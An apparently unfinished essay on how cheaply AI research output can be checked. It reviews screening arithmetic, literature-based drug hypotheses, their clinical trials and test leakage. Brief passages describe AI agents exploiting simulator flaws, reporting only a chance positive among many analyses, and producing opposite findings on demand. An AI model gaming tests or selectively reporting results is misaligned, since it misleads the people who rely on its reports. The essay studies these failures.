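# When AI research output can be checked cheaply: evidence from automated scientific discovery

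## What it takes to check a research result

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to propose scientific hypotheses and, in some cases, to test them. Researchers have built such programs for narrow problems since the 1960s. Recent systems based on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to write prose and code) can help with most stages of research. They search the literature, suggest hypotheses, write and run analyses, prove theorems and draft papers. They now produce ideas faster than people can test them. How far people can rely on the output depends on which parts they can check with little effort, and on what those checks leave unresolved.

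Checking a result, or verification, means finding out whether it is correct, new and relevant to its purpose. Many scientists now regard this step as the bottleneck of research. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warned that a flood of hypotheses could hinder science unless reliable ways of testing them grew alongside it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay drawing on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a gap between proposing ideas and validating them that is widening in most disciplines, with mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions. The company builds research agents and has an interest in calling their ideas abundant, but its admission that validation lags behind is harder to attribute to that interest. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why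 it needs human researchers* (2026) describes an everyday version of the problem, in which a scientist who gets an answer from a language model cannot tell a supported claim from an invented one without redoing the work. These sources offer arguments more than measurements, and none counts the hypotheses still waiting to be tested.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that AI has made plausible papers much easier to write without a matching fall in the effort of checking them. Writing a credible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which kept out much careless work before any reviewer saw it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models how readers respond as AI changes the effort of writing and checking. If AI makes only writing easier, readers run out of attention and check an ever narrower band of authors, ignoring unknown ones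 and trusting eminent ones unchecked. If AI cuts the effort of checking twice as fast as the effort of writing, the band widens until readers verify every paper. The model is stylised, but it shows that AI can leave science better or worse checked, depending on whether the effort of writing or checking falls faster.

### Four questions about a result

A complete check answers four questions. Is the result new? Did it pass its test? Does the test measure what people care about? Can a wrong result be discovered without serious harm?

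Novelty is often the quickest thing to judge about a result. Ma points out that a specialist can form a first opinion from an abstract, a figure and knowledge of the field. Developers of AI research systems still tend to skip this check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, most of them for computational research, and found that only 38% reported any method of checking novelty.

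The records needed to check whether a result passed its test are often missing. In the same survey, 83% of the systems came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Readers also need to know how many other analyses the researcher tried and dropped. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents data from the same US health survey and opposite instructions. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no such link. Both succeeded using defensible statistical choices. The first agent reported a small link with a p-value of 0.0006 (the chance of data at least this striking if no link existed), while the second reported no link, with a p-value of 0.855. The demonstration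 is weaker than it looks, because the second agent's margin of error includes the first agent's estimate. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two write-ups would misjudge how firm the evidence was.

Passing a test matters only as far as the test tracks something people want. A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one they care about, such as the response of cells in a dish in place of a patient's recovery. Ding and colleagues rank checks from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof, followed by executable tests, physical experiments, human judgement and finally a language model's opinion. They stress that different claims from the same system can have different levels of support. An automated laboratory that makes thin films can establish how well a particular film conducts without showing whether the theory behind the recipe holds outside the range it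 tried. Similarly, a proof checker can validate a proof of the wrong statement. Readers then trust the unchecked claim more because it appears beside a well-checked one.

Fields that are otherwise similar can differ in whether an error causes harm before anyone finds it. When a faulty program crashes on a test machine, the programmer can repair it without anyone being hurt, but researchers may discover that a theory about a drug is wrong only after the drug has harmed people who took it.

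### What checking costs

Checking a research result to a stated level of confidence takes money, elapsed time and expert labour, and can risk harm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) describes these requirements for the experimental sciences. By an estimate it cites, bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, and the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years despite advances in computational drug design. Genome sequencing, by contrast, has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Engineering can therefore make a check cheaper, while patient recruitment, monitoring and the need to beat existing treatments that keep improving can make it more expensive.

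The time a check takes is harder to shorten by spending more money. A trial for a chronic or neurodegenerative disease needs years of follow-up, and testing a claim about drought resistance in a crop requires growing seasons in several climates. *Scaling Science* (2026) notes that even in an ordinary laboratory, reactions and cell cultures take time and experiments use up samples, so someone must decide which measurement is worth making next.

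A flood of AI-written papers most directly increases the amount of expert labour needed for checking. According to Ma, a careful reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, confirm that the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods and keep track of the limitations. Every new reader has to repeat this work, because the structure of an argument is hard to see in prose. Ma proposes that authors map their claims and evidence once, so that everyone can inspect the map piece by piece, though it is still a hypothesis that this would reduce the work. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) instead recommends rationing human checking, starting with research that is uncertain, consequential and neglected. Medical research also needs trial volunteers, who are in short supply. Tomašev and colleagues expect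 AI to worsen this shortage if it produces treatments for ever smaller groups of patients, since each trial would have fewer people to recruit from.

Some tests also endanger people or property. New battery materials can explode or poison the people who handle them, and a planetary-scale climate experiment might be irreversible. Doctors can ethically randomise patients only while experts are uncertain which treatment is better, so they can't use the constant trial and error that software companies practise on their users.

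Researchers can often reduce all of these requirements by accepting a weaker proxy, such as a simulation that takes hours in place of an experiment that takes months. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters but warn against substituting them for experiments, partly because AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's flaws and fail in reality.

Software largely avoids this problem. Fa and Culjak explain that a coding agent can run every candidate program at once against tests and a specification, so each round removes wrong answers. An agent that reanalyses existing data can change its statistical model as often as it likes, but each change adds another explanation that fits the same data. Only a new experiment, designed so that rival explanations predict different outcomes, can rule some of them out.

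### The arithmetic of screening

When true hypotheses are rare, a test that takes little effort can produce more false positives than real discoveries. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this argument famous, and *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) develops a recent version of it.

Let p be the share of hypotheses that are true before testing, s the sensitivity of the test (the chance that a true hypothesis passes) and f its false positive rate (the chance that a wrong hypothesis passes). A false positive is a wrong hypothesis that passes. The hit rate is the share of all tested hypotheses that pass, which is ps + (1 − p)f. Among the passes, the share that are true is

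ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If each test costs c, each true find costs c/(ps) on average.

Suppose 1% of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a test passes 80% of true hypotheses (s = 0.8) and 5% of false ones (f = 0.05), both conventional values in statistics. Then 8 of the 10 true hypotheses pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones. Only 14% of the hypotheses that pass are true, and finding each true one takes an average of 125 tests. The hit rate, the share of all hypotheses that pass, is 5.8%. It would be 5% if every hypothesis were false, so a hit rate alone is poor evidence that a system has good ideas.

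Testing the survivors a second time raises the share that are true to 72%, if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. About 6.4 true hypotheses and 2.5 wrong ones pass both tests. The second round requires 58 tests on top of the original 1,000 and wrongly rejects one or two true hypotheses.

| Tests that a hypothesis has to pass | True passes | False passes | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
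| One test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Two independent tests | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Three independent tests | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Two tests, with a shared flaw behind one in five false positives | 6.4 | 11.9 | 35% |
| Two tests with identical errors | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

Pollanen's form of the calculation explains the jump. A pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by s/f, which is 16 in this example, so passing two independent tests multiplies them by 256. A larger sample cannot raise the odds as much while f stays at 0.05. Even if the test caught every true hypothesis, 83% of the passes would be false. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had already argued for replication, citing a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of 166 links studied three or more times, six replicated consistently.

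The gain from a second test depends entirely on how independent its errors are from those of the first. If it repeats the first test's errors, it adds nothing, since the same 8 true and 50 wrong hypotheses pass again. Partial overlap removes much of the gain, as the 35% in the table shows. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) shows more generally that successes which share a model, a shortcut or contaminated data soon stop adding evidence, however many accumulate. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the AI author is likely to share some of its errors.

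AI can also raise f without anyone noticing. An agent that tries 14 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a better than even chance of getting at least one, and it may report only that one. Judging output by its appearance is worse, because developers train language models to produce text that people find plausible, and wrong outputs can look almost as convincing as right ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with pictures that AI systems reconstruct from a person's brain activity. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do too. Realism then multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only about 1.06. Now suppose that the same reconstructions are tested on whether each can be matched to the picture the person saw among 100 candidates, and that 90% of genuine ones and 1% of spurious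 ones pass. Passing this test multiplies the odds by 90.

A test that is good enough early in a search may fail later. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that as a system uses up the easy discoveries, the false positive rate it can tolerate shrinks roughly in proportion to the true results that remain. In the notation above, if at most a tenth of the results that pass may be false and s = 0.8, f must stay below about 0.09% when 1% of hypotheses are true, and below about 0.009% when 0.1% are.

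Few tests outside mathematics and software come close to these figures, so experts still have to review what passes. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive how many candidates an expert must review for each valid one: 1 + (1 − p)f/(ps), or about 7 for the single test in the example. They also built an AI filter for mathematical solutions. On research-level problems, one version, set to discard at most 5% of valid solutions, still passed 42% of invalid ones. If 1% of solutions are valid, an expert using that filter would read about 45 solutions for each valid one, compared with 100 without it. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, and stronger ones should do better. For any given filter, though, a stricter setting saves reading time but discards more of the rare valid results.

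### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. It includes training methods, tests for deception and other hidden misbehaviour, tools for examining a model's internal workings, and ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Many AI developers want AI to do a large part of this work. There are few experienced alignment researchers, a company can run thousands of copies of a capable model at once, and if AI speeds up the building of stronger systems, safety work at a human pace will fall behind. Results in some parts of the field are easy to check, because an experiment can end in a score on data that the researcher never saw. Other parts help people judge whether a system is safe to use. The tests available for that judgement are proxies, several of them may miss the same problem, and the people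 who rely on them may discover a mistake only after it has done damage.

Other sciences have a longer record of testing what machines propose. Researchers assembled hypotheses from published papers, such as the 1980s proposal that fish oil might help people with a circulatory disorder, and doctors later tested these hypotheses in clinical trials. Developers have tested systems against known answers, built robots that run their own experiments, and tested language models' suggestions in the laboratory. Expert reviewers have graded AI-written ideas and reports, and computers have checked AI-written proofs line by line. In 2026 researchers began to publish experiments in which AI agents did alignment research, along with arguments about the parts of that research that no experiment can score.

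## Literature-based hypotheses followed into clinical trials

Literature-based discovery generates hypotheses by linking published findings that no one has yet connected. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, founded the field in 1986 with a proposal about fish oil and Raynaud's phenomenon, a condition in which cold or emotional stress makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes constrict. Swanson, who trained as a physicist and had no medical laboratory, searched databases of medical papers for what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Researchers have since run randomised trials of several treatments that he and his successors proposed or examined, so hypotheses drawn from the literature can be compared with patients' outcomes.

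### How Swanson joined two literatures

Swanson began with papers on Raynaud's, which often described patients' blood as tending to be more viscous than normal, with platelets that clump easily. He then looked for anything that changes these properties and found a large literature on fish oil. Its main active ingredient, eicosapentaenoic acid, makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. He based his argument on 25 articles about fish oil's effects on blood and 34 about how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's.

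Swanson also had to make sure that nobody had already connected the two groups of papers. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, explains in *Linking literatures* (1994) that Swanson used the index, which tracks citations between papers, to check that the groups were isolated. Two groups are isolated if neither cites the other and no third paper cites both. Swanson then read both groups closely to judge whether the medical argument was defensible. A computer helped with the searches, but he did the rest by hand.

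Researchers call this pattern the ABC model. Some papers link A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity), others link B to C (Raynaud's), and none links A to C. A link between A and C does not follow logically from the other two. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany the disease without causing the attacks. Swanson describes such a pair of findings as suggestive in his opening chapter of Bruza and Weeber's collection *Literature-based Discovery* (2008), and leaves the proof to the laboratory or clinic.

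The Raynaud's search was open discovery, in which the researcher starts with a known problem but doesn't know what it might be linked to. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects a link between A and C and looks for intermediate steps that could explain it. An open search can turn up a new idea, though Swanson warned of many dead ends. If a closed search leads to a correct hypothesis, it deserves only part of the credit because the initial suspicion came from elsewhere.

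Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program designed mainly for closed searches. The user runs a database search on each of two topics, and the program lists the words and phrases that occur in titles from both searches, filters out uninformative ones and ranks the rest. Smalheiser and Vetle Torvik describe an example in Bruza and Weeber's collection. They looked for connections between microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes) and Alu elements (stretches of DNA repeated throughout the human genome). The program compared 970 articles with 2,945 and returned 1,428 shared terms in less than a minute. Examining the top 100 took about half an hour.

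### Fish oil and Raynaud's phenomenon

Researchers at Albany Medical College reported the first results of a fish oil trial in April 1988, two years after Swanson's proposal. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published the full account, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, in February 1989. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo, without telling patients or assessors which was which. The fish oil supplied about 6.6 grams of omega-3 fatty acids a day. At the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks, the researchers measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers at several temperatures, using water baths as cold as 10°C, and timed how long the blood flow took to stop. Everyone took olive oil for the last five weeks.

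In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes at six weeks (p = 0.04). Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited. Five of 11 such patients on fish oil stopped having attacks in the cold test at the six- or 12-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. In the coldest bath, finger blood pressure was also 32 mm Hg higher in primary Raynaud's patients on fish oil than in those on olive oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues found no such improvement in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness such as scleroderma and more often leads to ulcers and tissue damage.

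Swanson (1989) cited the early report as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had published one of his original articles. The trial supports the hypothesis only weakly. The rise from 31 to 46 minutes is relative to the patients' own earlier results, so it does not by itself separate the effect of fish oil from the effect of taking part in a trial. The comparison of five in 11 with one in nine does include a placebo group. DiGiacomo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for it, but Fisher's exact test, a common choice for counts this small, gives about 0.16. The time to an attack in a laboratory is also a proxy for fewer and milder attacks in daily life, which is what patients want.

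### Whether the fish oil link was new

Ronald Kostoff, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Research, later disputed that Swanson had discovered anything. In *Literature-Related Discovery* (2007), Kostoff, Block and colleagues pointed to a surge of papers on fish oil and the circulation from the late 1970s onwards. The most damaging to Swanson's claim was a 1984 paper by Woodcock and colleagues, "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease", because doctors often count Raynaud's as a form of peripheral vascular disease (disease of the blood vessels outside the heart and brain). Kostoff and colleagues doubted that so many people could study fish oil's effect on viscosity without one of them thinking of Raynaud's. They called the link "an incremental discovery at best" and blamed poor indexing and narrow search terms for making it look new.

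They conceded that none of the earlier papers mentioned Raynaud's by name. That matters under Swanson's definition of novelty in his chapter for Bruza and Weeber, where a link is new if nobody has stated it in print, even if specialists may have known it privately. The chapter does not address the 1984 paper. Swanson adds that novelty depends on which literature one searches, since no one can prove that an idea appears nowhere. In the same collection, Kostoff's chapter *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?* (2008) reaches a milder verdict than the earlier review. Kostoff writes that fish oil "may or may not" have been a discovery, depending on whether the Raynaud's literature includes papers on peripheral vascular disease.

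Swanson has the better case on the narrow question, because nobody has produced an earlier paper that proposes fish oil for Raynaud's. But Kostoff's evidence makes the achievement smaller, since a specialist who had read the 1984 paper would have needed little further inference to reach the same idea. Kostoff and colleagues were also inconsistent, because they listed fish oil among the potential discoveries from their own search of the same period.

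Kostoff found clearer failures elsewhere. One program had proposed curcumin, a component of turmeric, for multiple sclerosis, Crohn's disease and several eye disorders. Kostoff searched for the same terms in papers and patents and found earlier proposals for all of these uses, including a 2002 paper on multiple sclerosis. Another system suggested insulin for Huntington's disease, based on similarities with diabetes. An expert told Kostoff that the problem in Huntington's is how the body releases insulin, so giving patients more of it should not be expected to treat the disease. In that case, the two literatures had remained unconnected because connecting them offered little benefit.

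A third proposal, to treat an enlarged heart with the antipsychotic chlorpromazine, had passed a test in mice. Kostoff objected that the drug has a long record of side effects in people, including some on the heart. The program had counted how often chlorpromazine and heart problems shared intermediate terms, but had not distinguished drugs that help the heart from drugs that harm it.

Kostoff recommends that researchers do four checks before announcing a discovery: search the papers on the disease for the proposed treatment, follow the citations, search the patents, and then consult experts on both the disease and the treatment. These checks need no patients and can stop a bad idea before a trial begins, but they can't show that a treatment works.

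### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's second well-known hypothesis, published in 1988, linked magnesium deficiency to migraine. His argument was more elaborate than for the first hypothesis: he traced eleven separate connections through intermediate topics such as the tone of blood vessels and type A personality. By 1994, Garfield reported, at least eight research groups had published evidence in favour of the hypothesis.

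Randomised trials have been less favourable. *Dietary Modulation of Migraine*, a review of diet and supplements, describes several. In 1996, Peikert and colleagues gave 81 adults either 600 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. Attacks became 41.6% less frequent with magnesium and 15.8% less frequent with placebo, a statistically significant difference, but the remaining attacks were no shorter or milder. In the same year, Pfaffenrath and colleagues compared a different magnesium salt, providing 486 mg of magnesium a day, with placebo in 69 patients over 12 weeks. About 29% of patients in each group improved by at least half. Side effects, mostly mild stomach and bowel complaints, affected 46% of those on magnesium and 24% of those on placebo.

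Such results can easily mislead, as a 2003 trial in 86 children shows. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in headache frequency between the magnesium and placebo groups (p = 0.88), even though the decline over 16 weeks was significant within the magnesium group (p = 0.0037) and not within the placebo group (p = 0.086). Headaches did become less severe with magnesium than with placebo.

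Reviewers of the trials have also disagreed. According to *Magnesium and Migraine*, a 2015 review of four placebo-controlled trials found some benefit in three of them but judged the evidence limited. A 2016 meta-analysis of ten trials of oral magnesium, published in English or Chinese, found large reductions in both the frequency and intensity of attacks. Some of those trials gave magnesium together with other substances, so magnesium may not account for the whole effect. *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, which compares several supplements in a single statistical model, estimates a less certain benefit of 0.82 fewer attacks a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 fewer attacks to 0.13 more.

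Magnesium probably has a modest benefit for migraine, but this remains uncertain after more than three decades. The eleven connections mostly show that magnesium could plausibly affect migraine. They provide little evidence about whether a daily supplement would prevent enough attacks for a patient to notice.

### Oestrogen, anti-inflammatory drugs and Alzheimer's disease

In 1996 Smalheiser and Swanson used closed searches to look for biological steps that could explain two suspected links with Alzheimer's disease. One involved oestrogen and the other indomethacin, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (a class that includes ibuprofen). Other researchers had already reported that people who took such drugs, and women who took oestrogen after the menopause, seemed less likely to develop the disease.

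The most demanding test of the oestrogen hypothesis was the Women's Health Initiative Memory Study, which randomly assigned women aged 65 or over to hormones or a placebo. In the first part, 4,532 women took either oestrogen plus a progestin or a placebo. After an average of four years, 40 women in the hormone group and 21 in the placebo group had probable dementia. The treatment had roughly doubled the risk, adding about 23 cases a year for every 10,000 women. In the second part, 2,947 women who had had a hysterectomy took either oestrogen alone or a placebo. There were 28 cases in the oestrogen group and 19 in the placebo group. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that oestrogen protects against dementia.

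Some researchers still argue that oestrogen might protect the brain if women start it around the menopause, an idea that a trial in older women could not test. But the hypothesis was wrong for the women in the study, and the treatment harmed some of them instead of protecting them.

The main prevention trial of anti-inflammatory drugs was ADAPT, the Alzheimer's Disease Anti-inflammatory Prevention Trial. It enrolled 2,528 people aged 70 or over with a family history of the disease and gave them naproxen, celecoxib or a placebo. Investigators halted treatment in December 2004 because of concern about heart attacks and strokes. Neither drug had reduced the number of people developing Alzheimer's, and later follow-up found no protection either. ADAPT tested other drugs in indomethacin's class but not indomethacin itself. A small trial of indomethacin, published in 2008, followed 51 Alzheimer's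 patients for a year and found no clear slowing of their decline.

The early studies of oestrogen probably misled people because women who chose hormone therapy tended to be healthier and better educated than those who did not. Searching for mechanisms does little to prevent this kind of error, because the medical literature contains millions of papers and a determined reader can usually find a plausible biological explanation for an association, even a false one.

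### Baricitinib and COVID-19

The best-known recent success came from BenevolentAI, a London company that uses AI to look for drugs. It maintains a knowledge graph, a database of links between things such as drugs, proteins and diseases, and uses machine learning to extract many of those links from published papers. In late January 2020, its researchers searched for approved drugs that might both hinder the new coronavirus and reduce the inflammation it causes. They cut 378 candidates to six within two days, according to *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), a blog post by Elicit, which sells AI tools for searching papers. They chose baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, partly for its safety record and partly because it binds strongly to AAK1, a protein that helps the virus enter cells. They published the proposal in February.

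The US Food and Drug Administration authorised baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020, based on a trial called ACTT-2. All 1,033 patients received the antiviral drug remdesivir, and half also received baricitinib. Adding baricitinib shortened the median time to recovery from eight days to seven. It also lowered the share of patients who died within 28 days from 7.8% to 5.1%, but there were so few deaths that this difference could have been due to chance. Elicit describes the effect as large, which overstates a one-day reduction in recovery time.

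Two later trials provided firmer evidence about deaths. COV-BARRIER compared baricitinib with a placebo in 1,525 hospital patients, most of whom were also taking steroids. The trial's main measure, the share of patients who died or came to need high-flow oxygen or a ventilator, was 27.8% with baricitinib and 30.5% with placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference. The gap in deaths alone was much larger, at 8% with baricitinib and 13% with placebo. If this had been the last trial, a sceptic could fairly have said that the drug had failed its planned test and succeeded on another.

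RECOVERY, a large British trial, settled most of that doubt in 2022. Among 8,156 hospital patients, 14% of those receiving usual care died within 28 days, compared with 12% of those who also received baricitinib, or about one death prevented for every 80 patients treated. This effect was smaller than COV-BARRIER had suggested, but better established. The RECOVERY investigators combined their results with those of eight earlier trials and found that baricitinib reduced deaths by about a fifth.

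The trials measured deaths and recoveries, so they could not show whether BenevolentAI was right about why baricitinib would work. They could not separate an effect on viral entry from an effect on inflammation. Dexamethasone and tocilizumab, which also suppress the immune response, reduced deaths in RECOVERY, so reduced inflammation is the more likely explanation. Doctors can prescribe baricitinib without knowing which effect matters, but researchers who wanted to use AAK1 to find another antiviral drug would need a separate experiment.

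### The delay and cost of a clinical verdict

In each of these cases, finding a hypothesis took far less time than testing it. The wait for test results depended mostly on the disease and on whether someone was ready to run a trial.

| Hypothesis | Proposed or examined | Main trial results | Participants | Time each person was followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | 1986 | 1988–89 | 32 | 17 weeks |
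| Magnesium for migraine | 1988 | 1996–2003 | 69 to 86 per trial | 12–16 weeks |
| Oestrogen against dementia | 1996 | 2003–04 | 4,532 and 2,947 | 4–5 years on average |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | 2020 | 2020–22 | 1,033 to 8,156 per trial | 28 days for deaths |

Baricitinib had nearly every advantage as a candidate for clinical trials. Regulators had already approved it for another disease, so doctors knew a good deal about its safety. Hospitals were full of eligible patients, most of whom would recover or die within a month, and governments were funding trials that could add new drugs while under way. A hypothesis about preventing dementia has none of these advantages. To test one, investigators have to recruit thousands of healthy people, treat them for years and accept that the treatment might harm them.

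A trial may also have begun for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis it appears to test. The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study began enrolling women in 1996, the same year as Smalheiser and Swanson's paper, because oestrogen was already a popular treatment with a suspected benefit. DiGiacomo and colleagues said they ran their trial because the fatty acids have a helpful effect on blood vessels when tissue is short of blood. The interval between a literature-based proposal and a trial can therefore be shorter than the time the proposal alone would have taken to prompt one.

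A half-hour search on microRNAs and Alu elements led Smalheiser and Torvik to a neglected series of papers and a testable idea about how cells control their genes, but it saved them very little of the total work. They had no grant that would cover the experiments and thought the idea was unlikely to win them a new one. For two other hypotheses, they wrote to scientists who could have run the tests, and got either no reply or a short, dismissive one.

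### The hypotheses nobody tested

We can't tell from these case histories how often literature-based hypotheses are right. People remember fish oil and baricitinib because they did well, and nobody kept the full list of proposals needed to calculate a success rate. By 2008 Smalheiser and Torvik had published about a dozen individual predictions, and an account of how scientists used Arrowsmith included another dozen. That year, Kostoff knew of no major clinical trial of a hypothesis from the field. Elicit's 2025 survey still found that discoveries that reached trials or became approved drugs were "few and far between".

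The gap is partly due to the number of candidates. Kostoff and colleagues searched the Raynaud's literature again without the filters that Swanson's successors had used to shorten their lists. They examined about 270,000 phrases and found roughly 130 potential discoveries. Testing each one in a trial as small as the fish oil study would take more than 4,000 patients. If none of the treatments worked, six or seven would still pass on average at the usual 5% threshold. Without trials, the length of the list is mainly a count of ideas that still need checking, though Kostoff and colleagues present it as a strength of their method.

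COVID-19 trials give a rough idea of the failures that usually go unreported, because doctors tested many repurposed drugs in the same patient population and reported the results whether or not the drugs worked. The RECOVERY trial found that hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir–ritonavir, azithromycin, colchicine and aspirin did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. Researchers chose most of these drugs using their own judgement rather than a knowledge graph, so the failures are not direct evidence about BenevolentAI's method. But they show that existing drugs often fail in trials even when there are reasonable arguments for trying them, so one success is weak evidence that a system can identify effective drugs.

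Smalheiser and Torvik, by contrast, argue against judging a literature-based prediction by whether someone tests it, because that depends on funding and fashion. They argue against judging it even by whether it turns out to be true, because the method analyses what people have written, which need not match nature. They would instead count how many scientists use a tool and how often. That is a sensible way to judge a search engine, but it doesn't help someone decide how much to trust a machine's proposals, because a popular tool can still lead its users to treatments that fail.

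For a fair estimate, researchers would have to list hypotheses in advance and test all of them, or a random sample, alongside proposals from another source. Clinical trials are too slow and expensive for that, so developers have mostly checked whether new programs could rediscover Swanson's fish oil and magnesium links. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, suggested widening the test to other established findings. A developer would give a program only the papers published before a chosen date, then check whether it found what researchers established later.

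## Tests against answers already known

Bekhuis was describing a retrospective test, which checks whether a system can find an answer that people already have. Such a test needs no patients or laboratory, and the developer can repeat it after every change to the program. In one form, called rediscovery, the developer picks a famous case, usually one of Swanson's. In the other, called time-slicing, the developer scores the program's proposals against all the papers published after a certain date. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) examined 176 papers and found that rediscovery was by far the most common way to evaluate a system.

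### Where fish oil and magnesium ranked

An open search that starts from Raynaud's will almost always reach fish oil eventually, because almost any two medical topics share some third topic. The important result is therefore how high fish oil ranks. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used a desktop computer to build a network from 12.9 million database records. The network covered about 113,000 drugs, genes, diseases and other items, and linked any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. When Wren ranked items by the number of links they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. The records ran to May 2003, long after Swanson's papers, so this was not a strict test of foresight.

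Counting shared links favours vague terms that turn up everywhere, such as "blood" and "females". Wren therefore tried a second ranking based on mutual information, which compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

M(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

If two unrelated terms each appear in 10% of records, they should appear together in about 1%, which gives M = 1. To score an indirect link between A and C, Wren took the smaller of M(A, B) and M(B, C) for each intermediate term B, then averaged these values.

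Ranking by mutual information instead of counting moved both of Swanson's answers down the list, fish oil to 1,512th and magnesium to 458th. But mutual information did better on a broader test, in which Wren took 50 randomly chosen items and measured how early each ranking listed the most informative links already in the literature. It scored 43%, and counting scored 9%. A developer who looked only at fish oil and magnesium would have preferred counting. Wren doubted that reproducing Swanson's results was a sensible goal, because it assumes that his route to them was the correct one.

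A low rank means many trials for anyone who has to test candidates from the top. If everything above fish oil is useless and each trial has the usual 5% chance of a false positive, a tester using Wren's first list would run 1,024 trials before reaching fish oil, and about 51 useless candidates would pass. If each trial were as small as the Albany study, they would require nearly 33,000 patients in total. In practice, a specialist would strike out "females" and everything that doctors had already linked to Raynaud's. The specialist would then be doing much of the selecting, so less of any success would be due to the ranking.

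### Filters chosen with the answer in mind

Ten years later, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, ranked magnesium first on the migraine list, tied with carbon. They used only papers from before each of Swanson's discoveries, and trained a classifier to discard intermediate topics that seemed irrelevant. Its 80 training examples came from another of his cases, indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease. Fish oil rose from 141st to 45th as the team added filters.

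| Ranking method | Fish oil for Raynaud's | Useless candidates expected to pass a trial before fish oil | Magnesium for migraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren: number of shared links | 1,025th | 51 | 166th |
| Wren: mutual information | 1,512th | 76 | 458th |
| Cheng and colleagues: all intermediate topics | 141st | 7 | 2nd |
| Cheng and colleagues: classifier and topic filters | 45th | 2 | 1st (tied) |

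Magnesium ranked second or fourth even before the classifier discarded anything, so the classifier explains little of the improvement on Wren's result. What was allowed on the list probably mattered more. Wren's lists mixed new links with known ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues removed anything that papers had already connected to the disease. They also restricted the final candidates to elements, ions, isotopes, vitamins and lipids, which they describe as dietary factors. They took this restriction from earlier teams that were also trying to reproduce Swanson's results. It is reasonable for someone who wants a dietary treatment, but a researcher in 1988 with no idea what might help migraine would have had to consider drugs and hormones too.

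Some of those teams had given their programs even more help. Marc Weeber and colleagues started from three intermediate topics Swanson had identified. Fish oil ranked seventh in the search through platelet clumping and 20th in the search through blood viscosity, but did not appear in the third. Thilakaratne and colleagues report that another team supplied only the 65 articles Swanson had cited in his fish oil paper. Picking those articles out of the medical literature was a large part of the original achievement.

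These are forms of leakage, in which the answer to a test, or a strong hint of it, reaches the system. Leakage can happen without any intent to cheat. A developer who knows the answer can adjust a program until fish oil rises in its ranking, and then has no obvious reason to keep adjusting. The program may then work for Raynaud's and little else. Thilakaratne and colleagues suspect this of Arrowsmith, which reproduced some of Swanson's discoveries but missed his link between the amino acid arginine and somatomedin C, a growth hormone. One miss is weak evidence of a general fault, but a developer who tests only one or two cases would not have even that evidence.

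### Predicting later papers

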